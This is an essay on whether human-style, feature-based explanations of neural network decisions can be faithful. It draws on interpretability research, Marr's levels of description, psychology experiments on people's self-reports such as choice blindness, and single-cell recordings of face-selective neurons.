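# Whether human-style explanations of neural network decisions can be faithful

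## What the question is and the terms it needs

People usually explain a judgement by naming a few features of what they judged, such as saying that an animal is a dog because of its ears and wet nose. Many explanations of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current systems that recognise images or write text, take the same form. But a network computes with long lists of numbers, and nothing in its design guarantees that any of them relate to ears or noses. An explanation in human terms may therefore be convincing without accurately describing what the network computed.

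Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, wrote an essay for Communications of the ACM in reply to Matt Welsh's statement there in January 2023 that nobody actually understands how large AI models work. Hill imagines an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, which has learned to recognise dogs. People look inside and are puzzled to find no node for "wet nose", and Hill asks why they expected one. People can recognise things without correctly stating how, so someone who mentions the nose and the fur may be responding to the gait, the tilt of the head or the shape of the muzzle. Features that seem obvious may also be particular to one culture. Past Western societies described personality in terms of blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody today would expect to find nodes for those.

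Hill concludes that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided, but the argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It removes a reason to expect a node for ears, but it can't show that there is none, and some researchers have found something close to one. Google's *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* describes detectors inside an image network that respond to floppy ears and raise the score for "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Experiments are needed to tell whether a given network has such a detector.

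### What a network does between input and output

A picture enters a network as numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point. The network's units sit in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function. If yᵢ is the output of unit i in the lower layer and wⱼᵢ is the weight on its connection to unit j, the total is xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ. A layer's *activation* is the list of numbers it holds while the network processes one input. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score for each possible label, and the answer is the label with the highest score.

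Training sets a network's weights automatically. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure on which training is still based. It runs the network on examples and measures the gap between the actual and desired outputs. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the gap, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows it, and repeats the process many times. The examples specify the inputs and desired outputs but not what the units in between, the "hidden" units, should do, so nothing inside a trained network is labeled.

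Hidden units have no labels, but training can make them encode features that people have words for. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Its input had a separate unit for each of 24 people and each of 12 relationships, and it had to supply the person who completed a fact such as "Colin has aunt ...". After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, it also got the remaining four right. The researchers then inspected the weights leading into six hidden units. One unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the branch of the family, and a third encoded a person's generation, although nothing in the input marked it.

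That network was very small, whereas language models have billions of weights. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers understand the hardware and can write down every matrix multiplication, yet find it hard to say what an individual weight is for or how the model reaches a decision. Hill calls deep learning a "white box" because all the calculations are open to view. Both descriptions are right, since someone can see all the arithmetic and still lack a shorter answer to the "why" question.

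### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *post-hoc explanation* comes after a decision, from a process other than the one that made the decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a system with two models. The first chooses actions, and the second turns the first model's internal state into a sentence about strategy. The second model was trained to produce explanations like those human players had given, and its training never checked them against how the first model chose its actions. Lipton also counts people's spoken explanations as post-hoc, since deciding and explaining may be distinct processes in a person, and psychologists have found that people sometimes misreport their own reasons. The term describes only where an explanation comes from, so a post-hoc explanation may well be correct, as an accident investigator's can be.

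An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

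On their view, human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They can judge whether the explanation fits their own idea of a good reason, which is plausibility. Comparing the explanation with reasons that people wrote in advance has the same defect, and is especially misleading when the model makes a mistake, because a true account of a mistake will often look like a bad reason.

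Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show what mattered to the model. The case is artificial, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

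Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information and will depart from what the model did on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counter-example to a method will therefore find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This seems right for methods and for accounts that try to cover a model's whole reasoning. It applies less obviously to a narrow claim about one case. For example, the claim that the network would not have answered "dog" if the ears had been covered is true or false of a given picture, however much it leaves out.

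Researchers still routinely distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, and still complain that there is no settled way to test for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Part of the difficulty is that faithfulness is defined as accuracy about a model's "reasoning process", and it is not obvious what that process is. If it is only the arithmetic, then an explanation that refers to features such as ears is false before anyone tests it.

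### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the usual reason for rejecting that conclusion in *Vision* (1982), where he compares a complex system to gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature, pressure and density, without an equation for each particle. Temperature is real even though no single particle has one. But the physicist needs an argument that this description is consistent with the description of the particles.

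Marr describes information-processing systems at three levels, which he illustrates with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. The middle level covers how the device represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them, such as adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register, using neurons instead of transistors.

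A statement at any of these levels can be true or false. Saying that the register multiplies is wrong at the top level, and saying that it works in Roman numerals is wrong at the middle level, however the register is wired. A *high-level account*, meaning an explanation in a few nameable features, concepts, rules or steps, can therefore be tested like any other.

Several groups have applied Marr's scheme to neural networks, including Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with three statements about a language model, one for each level. The model can complete sentences grammatically; it does so by finding the subject, determining whether it is singular or plural, and choosing the matching verb; and a certain set of neurons encodes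 the subject's number. The middle level is the difficult one to describe. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that, without further interpretation, researchers can describe it only trivially, by calling the activations the representation and all the network's arithmetic the procedure. Researchers have to discover any more informative description and then show that it holds.

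### Three claims in one sentence

The explanation "it said dog because of the ears and the nose" cannot be tested until it is clear what it claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes the general point that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, that accuracy requires a definite claim, and that common forms of explanation do not specify which claim is being made.

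A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), gives an example of the confusion this causes. Some text classifiers work in two stages. A selector highlights a few words, and a predictor sees only those words and assigns the label. But the selector can signal the label through the positions of the words it picks, for instance by picking words near the start for one label and near the end for another. When Jacovi and Goldberg gave a new classifier only the positions of the highlighted words, it predicted one such system's labels for film reviews 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A reader who sees the highlights will assume that the meaning of those words decided the label. This result casts doubt on that assumption, even though the predictor saw no other words, but it does not prove that the predictor used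 the positions.

The sentence about the dog has at least three readings. The first is a *claim about dependence*: the output would change if certain *input features*, nameable properties of the input such as pointed ears, were different. Testing this claim requires a *counterfactual input*, a picture that differs from the original in the chosen feature. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made such pictures by sliding a grey square across photographs and recording the network's scores at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the score for "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the top answer became "tennis ball". If the score had not changed, the claim that the answer depended on the face would have been false.

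There are two complications. The first is that photographs rarely contain grey squares, so the score may fall partly because the picture no longer resembles anything from training. A picture of the same dog with different ears makes a cleaner test, if one is available. The second is that "depends on" is easy to confuse with "is enough for". One common test removes the named features and looks for a large drop from s(x), the score for "dog" on the full picture; another keeps only the named features and looks for a small drop. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever it detects ears or a tail. On a picture with both, the ears are enough for the answer, yet covering them doesn't change it. If a network requires both, covering the ears changes the answer, but the ears alone don't produce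 it.

On the second reading, the sentence is a *claim about content*, namely that some internal state of the network stands for ears and another for the nose. What makes a state stand for something has long been disputed. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the proposals by four properties that such a state may have: it carries information about the thing, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is one that later stages could use, and later stages do use it. The weakest standard requires only information, and by that standard a person's heart rate represents excitement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds the condition that the state must be capable of error. If a unit that normally tracks ears also switches on for a folded napkin, and the network answers "dog", it is natural to say that the network misrepresented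 the napkin as an ear.

Baker and colleagues let each field choose its own standard. The claim here contains the word "because", so the state must both carry information about ears and be used by the network. A state that tracks ears perfectly but affects nothing downstream is not part of the reason for the answer. The claim fails if the state responds just as strongly to handbags. It also fails if the state tracks ears well but the later layers and the output don't change when researchers make an *intervention*, which here means deliberately changing the state while keeping the picture the same.

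The content of a network's states can differ from what its output depends on. In another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a car, the most active feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's score was most sensitive to the wheel. A network might also classify an image as "dog" only when the nose is in view, yet have no state for noses, only many states for dark patches, edges and textures that a nose affects. Hill imagines roughly this kind of network. Hill's doubt concerns content, and "it depended on the nose" could still be true of a network with no node for "wet nose".

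The third reading, a *claim about steps*, is the most demanding. It means that the network first detected the ears and the nose and then used those findings to arrive at "dog". Correct answers are weak evidence for this, because different procedures can give the same results. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two procedures by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, and both computed the same thing. Experiments on human perception could still help tell them apart, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. The results favoured the second procedure.

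Researchers can also examine a network's internal states. If an early layer settles the answer before any state representing ears has formed, detecting ears was not a step in reaching that answer. Researchers can also set the ear state to the value it takes for an earless animal and let the computation continue. If the output differs from what the stated steps would yield without ears, the account is wrong. Causal abstraction, the formal test of a high-level account, builds on comparisons like this.

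A claim about steps also involves claims about content, because each step works on something. Some networks consist of named modules, which the system assembles into a plan for each question and then runs in order. The plan can be a false account even though it looks faithful by construction and the modules run in exactly the order listed, because a module may not perform the operation it is named for. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Subramanian and colleagues on such cases.

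## How people arrive at the reasons they give for their judgements

People often explain their judgements by naming features of the thing they judged, and psychologists have tested how accurate those explanations are. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people who are asked why they liked or chose something work out what would plausibly have caused the judgement, and that this feels to them like introspection. Later work has narrowed that conclusion a good deal.

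### Influences that people failed to report

Nisbett and Wilson usually changed one part of a situation for some participants and not for others. They measured whether the two groups' judgements differed, then asked the participants whether that part had affected their judgements. Comparing the groups shows whether it did, so the result can contradict what people say.

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident, when they tried and failed to manipulate the smell of some clothes and found an effect of position instead. In one of these studies, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.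 People cited the knit, sheerness or weave, which are sensible reasons for liking stockings but can't explain a preference between identical pairs. It is less clear why position mattered, but Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people carried over a shopper's habit of not choosing until they had seen everything.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. For example, learning "ocean-moon" might make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight prompts doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically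 about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports did not match the actual influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been affected.

People can also get the direction of an influence wrong. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made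 them dislike him.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and participants had to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. They said that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. One participant, a professor of psychology, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, helped nobody. Everyone who saw this useless hint before the useful one credited the useless hint and denied that the moving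 cord had played any part.

People also reported influences that had no apparent effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55 per cent of them said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Their ratings were no lower than anyone else's. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that they were no better than the participants at predicting which influences were real.

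### Guesses drawn from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people don't observe the causes of their judgements, they explain them using *causal theories*, beliefs about what sort of thing leads to what sort of response. A culture supplies some of these theories as explicit rules, such as that drivers stop because the light changes. People absorb others without noticing, or improvise them based on how well a cause seems to fit an effect. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the guests may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there.

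This account predicts that an outsider who holds the same theories as the participant, but knows only the outline of the situation, will name the same causes, including the wrong ones. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five things: whether the woman was described as attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants judged her on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Observers who had never seen the file answered questions such as how a person's good looks would affect how much they liked that person. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

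| Judgement | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Each correlation covers only five factors, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern is clear. Participants were accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but not at all accurate about the other judgements. In every case, they agreed closely with observers who had not made the judgement. This agreement reveals little when both groups are right, since the participants might have looked inward while the observers reasoned. Shared mistakes are harder to explain unless both groups relied on the same theories.

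Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a correct report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Even the near-perfect reports about intelligence fail this test. Nisbett and Wilson's account also explains why false reasons are so persuasive. If speakers choose reasons because they are plausible, listeners with the same theories will accept them whether or not they are true. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human approval cannot measure faithfulness also applies to people's accounts of themselves.

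### What a difference between groups can show

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their argument in a form that no evidence could refute.

These experiments measured effects on groups, but each participant was explaining only their own response. Suppose that "ocean-moon" had the average effect and raised the share of students who answered "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent. About half of those who gave that answer would then have given it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may have been the true reason for some of them. There is no way to identify those students from the experiment. The researchers knew that the prompt worked because they had seen how students answered without it, which no participant had seen. Nisbett and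 Wilson concede that the prompt may have been necessary for an answer but not sufficient, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, disputes the conclusions people have drawn from the stockings experiment. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is the only proper target of introspection, and that they mistake reasoning about a decision, or thinking back on it, for introspection. The distinction between causes and process is fair. A shopper might correctly remember handling each pair, comparing them and finding the last one smoothest, without knowing that its position had produced that impression. The shopper would remember the steps correctly but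 be wrong about what the choice depended on. But the explanation "because of the knit" is a claim about what the choice depended on, so it is still false if any of the other identical pairs would have been chosen in the same position.

### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Researchers avoided the problem with groups by using a card trick to catch individuals giving reasons that could not have been their own. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The participant pointed to one, and the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to give the participant the rejected face instead.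 The participant picked up the photograph and explained the choice while holding it.

The researchers analysed 354 swaps, after excluding two people who saw how a badly performed trick worked. Participants noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13 per cent. Including every swap identified in a later interview raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but were no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted a swap if there had been one. Johansson and Hall's group calls this effect *choice blindness*.

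The experiment with swapped photographs is the closest experimental parallel to explaining "dog" by the ears and the nose, because people justified a judgement about a picture by pointing to things visible in it. Some of their reasons named a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Some, such as "she had a nice face", fitted either photograph. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the rest.

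Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), from the same laboratory, then looked for subtler signs of invention in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They repeated the experiment with 80 people and compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, counting hedges, pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, pronouns and many other features. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for longer, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives to explain choices they had really made. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. Chance would produce about two such differences across the 47 comparisons of word use in the new material, so people may give no verbal sign that they are inventing an explanation.

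How an explanation sounds, then, is no guide to whether it is true. It is much harder to say whether people also invent their reasons on ordinary trials. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading in which people normally invent their reasons and truthful reporting is what needs proof. Their results fit this reading, but they also fit a milder one. The participants were looking at a photograph while they spoke, and some may have sincerely described what was attractive about it without consulting their memory of the choice. Some reasons fitted only the original face, which shows that the memory sometimes survived. People also do not simply accept whatever outcome they receive. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action.

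Brain surgery has produced starker examples. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Each half then receives only what appears on the opposite side of the person's view, and usually only the left half controls speech. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, known as P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed him a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to pick pictures that went with what he saw. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. He explained that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had no information about the snow, so he explained the shovel using the information that half did have. Gazzaniga later called the process that produces such stories the *interpreter*. Cases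 like this show that a person can give a false reason fluently and without lying, but not how often people with intact brains do it.

### Reporting during a task and after it

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon attributed inaccurate self-reports to when and how researchers asked their questions. From 1980 onwards they argued that people can accurately say aloud what they are attending to while they work on a problem, because that information is in short-term memory. In their view, people who are asked later why they did something infer what they don't remember. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents this dispute as typical of the divide over introspection, and quotes Ericsson and Simon's description of verbal reports as "a rich source of data".

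Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered seconds or minutes after the event, and the two researchers acknowledge that people might report their thinking more accurately if someone interrupted them in the middle of a judgement or trained them to observe themselves. But they doubted that people would be observing the process itself. An acquaintance told them that he had recalled his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. In their view, he had reported an intermediate result, which did not explain how the uncle's name came to mind. This distinction seems too strict for most purposes. Someone who wants to know what steps a person took usually wants the intermediate results in the right order, and the uncle's surname is one of them.

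People can report some aspects of a mental process but not others, even in a simple task. In *Limits on Introspection*, people estimated after each trial how long they had spent on it. Their estimates closely tracked their real response times when they had only one task, but left out the delay caused by interference from a second task.

### Choices that people described accurately

The best evidence that people can know why they chose something comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. For each study they recruited about 300 Americans who, as a group, matched the population in age, race and gender. In two of the studies each person made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent, and in a third, between real films. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the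 traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before answering. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these ratings with weights inferred from the choices alone. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute k a weight wₖ and values a home as V = Σₖ wₖaₖ, where aₖ is the home's score on that attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. The person then tends to pick the home with the higher value. Many people simplify this and may base the choice on a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much.

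A person's choices can reveal which method they used. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 0.395 for A and 0.405 for B, so someone who did this full calculation would choose B, while someone who looked only at size would choose A. From 100 choices, the researchers could estimate the weights and the method that best fitted each person. Only 40 per cent of the participants used the full calculation. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look more ignorant of their own choices than they were.

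For each participant, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, in which everyone saw the same pairs, and 0.86 in the second, which generated new pairs for each person. For films it averaged 0.57. The averages for homes are somewhat inflated because about half of the participants relied on one attribute and could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. Without those people, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82, and the average for films, where fewer people chose that way, fell to 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it fully correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from random guessing.

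A high correlation alone would not have convinced Nisbett and Wilson, who could reply that anyone knows renters care about size. So Morris and colleagues applied Nisbett and Wilson's test, which compares the people who made the choices (the deciders) with observers. The observers were new participants, who each saw all of one decider's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. They earned more money the more accurate they were, while the deciders earned nothing extra. The observers did fairly well, but the deciders did better. The deciders' average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also more likely to identify the right method.

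This result surprised decision scientists. Before seeing the findings, 147 of them predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and the highest guess, made by three of them, was 0.80. Their average forecast for the choice of method, 36 per cent correct, was almost exactly right.

The deciders' advantage shows that they had information the observers lacked, but they may not have got it by introspection. Someone who has always hated small flats could guess their own weights from that knowledge. Two findings count against this explanation. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled their decider in traits such as age and background were no better at guessing. Morris and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether the deciders used introspection. They also found that accuracy ranged from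 nearly perfect to worse than chance, and that people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

### Why some reports are better than others

The participants in the newer studies differed from the people who chose stockings mainly in the kind of influence they had to report. Each home came with a table of named attributes, which the participants had to read and weigh against one another, so they had already considered the relevant causes in words. In the stocking study, the cause was a pair's position on a table, which nobody would think of as a reason to prefer it. Timing can't be the main difference, because the participants in the newer studies also gave their reports afterwards, and had to summarise 100 choices instead of one.

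The studies also asked different questions. Morris and colleagues asked how much each of the nine listed attributes had mattered. The questionnaire did not ask about position, and the researchers had randomised the order of the homes, so it would not have revealed whether people also favoured the home in a particular position. The same person could easily be accurate about choosing a rental and mistaken about a choice made while shopping, because people can know the relative importance of the reasons they considered and still miss an influence they never thought of as a reason.

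Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their judgements correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Later results fit this prediction quite well, but Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic in supposing that an observer would then do equally well. They also thought formal training helps, because it supplies explicit rules. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can report roughly how they weigh the evidence, perhaps because their teachers told them how to weigh it.

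By any of these measures, people are unlikely to report accurately how they recognise an animal. Recognition is fast, involves no table of attributes, and rarely requires deliberation. Nisbett and Wilson treat perception as the clearest case of a process closed to introspection, and remark that it would be absurd to ask someone how far they relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. People can still readily name a dog's ears and nose, because they can see both and everyone knows that dogs have them. Someone who knew only that the answer was "dog" could name them too, without ever seeing the picture.

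## What brains and networks respond to when they recognise something

People cannot observe how they recognise a dog, but if they say they recognised it by its ears and nose, they might still be right about which features their brains used, provided the brain uses states that represent those features. Neuroscientists have looked for such states by recording single brain cells, and AI researchers have looked for them by examining single units in networks. Both have found some cells or units that respond to something a familiar word describes, and many that do not.

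### How a monkey's brain encodes a face

Macaques have small brain regions, known as face patches, where many cells respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) worked out what these cells encode. To describe faces in numbers, they marked 58 points on each of 200 photographs and used the positions of the points to record each face's shape. They then warped every face to the average shape, which left only its surface appearance. A statistical method reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each, which captured most of the differences between faces. Each face was then a point in a 50-dimensional space, and choosing a new point produced a new, realistic face. Most dimensions changed several parts of the face together. The main shape dimension, for example, altered the hairline, the width of the face and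 the height of the eyes.

Chang and Tsao showed two monkeys 2,000 of these artificial faces and recorded the firing of 205 cells. Each cell's firing rate roughly followed a simple formula, which She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write as

r = c·f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is the cell's list of weights, and c₀ is a constant. The term c·f means c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + ..., the same kind of weighted sum that a unit in an artificial network computes. The weights define a line through face space, called the cell's axis. The cell's response changes when a face moves along this axis but not when it moves at right angles to it.

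Suppose faces varied in only two ways, and a cell had the weights (6, 8) and a constant of 20 spikes per second. A face at (1, 0.5) would make the cell fire at 6 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 20 = 30 spikes per second. A face at (−1, 2) might look quite different, but the cell would still fire at −6 + 16 + 20 = 30. The step between the two faces is (−2, 1.5), which is at right angles to the cell's axis because 6 × (−2) + 8 × 1.5 = 0. A face at (1.6, 1.3) is further along the axis and would raise the rate to 40.

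Chang and Tsao tested this prediction on real cells. They calculated a cell's axis during the recording, generated faces that differed only at right angles to it, and showed them to the monkey. The cell responded almost identically to these faces, even though they looked nothing like one another. An older theory holds that each cell stores one particular face and responds less the more a new face differs from it. A model based on that theory explained about 42 per cent of the variation in the responses to new faces, whereas the axis model explained 57 per cent. No model could have explained much more than 71 per cent, because the cells' responses varied even when the same face was shown again.

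Suppose someone says they recognised a colleague by his close-set eyes. In the example with two dimensions, moving the eyes closer together might shift a face by (0.5, 0), and raising the hairline might shift it by (0, 0.375). Either change would add three spikes per second, so you could not tell from the cell's rate which had happened. Most other cells would also respond somewhat to eye spacing, each combining it with different features. No cell in this example stands for close-set eyes, but the spacing could be calculated from many cells together. Chang and Tsao reconstructed whole faces in this way, by running the formula backwards. When they compared a reconstructed face with 40 candidates, they identified the right one about 75 per cent of the time.

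The formula allows a cell's axis to coincide with a property that people can name. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) found cells in one face patch that were tuned to the geometry of facial features. Most of these cells fired faster as a feature grew larger or smaller. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) found one cell that mainly tracked gender and another that tracked smiling. They had trained a network to compress 2,100 faces into a few numbers that varied independently, and its units matched single cells better than Chang and Tsao's dimensions did. But when 300 people chose a label for each of the network's 11 units from 17 options, on average only 32 per cent agreed on one label, compared with 12 per cent expected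 by chance. Agreement on individual units ranged from 11 to about 71 per cent.

Even an accurate label may apply for only a fraction of a second. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, face cells used much the same axis for faces as for other objects, one that separates faces from everything else. The axis for faces then changed abruptly, and the cells began to encode details that distinguish one face from another. In 62 per cent of the cells in one patch, the axis reversed along the main dimensions. The axis also changes, after a delay, when the monkey already knows the face (She and colleagues). A label for such a cell therefore has to specify when it applies and to which pictures.

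None of this proves that the monkey uses these cells to recognise individuals. In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object that researchers can decode information from cells that play no part in the task. They ask whether face cells would have responded in an equally orderly way to a 50-dimensional space of round fruit. They add that monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell individual monkey faces apart, and that destroying the region where most of the face patches lie only slightly impairs this ability. Shi and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which stimulating face patches distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects. This is evidence that the brain uses the cells to see faces, though not specifically to tell individuals apart.

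### Cells that respond to one person

Some cells in the human brain fit a name much better. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded brain cells in eight people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One unit (a single cell or a few neighbouring cells recorded together) responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and hardly at all to 80 other pictures. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some in a Catwoman costume, as well as to a drawing of her and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. Photographs, drawings and letters share no simple visual pattern, so the unit seems to have responded to the person's identity.

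A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Its response matched what the patient took the building to be, so it misrepresented the temple rather than having two meanings.

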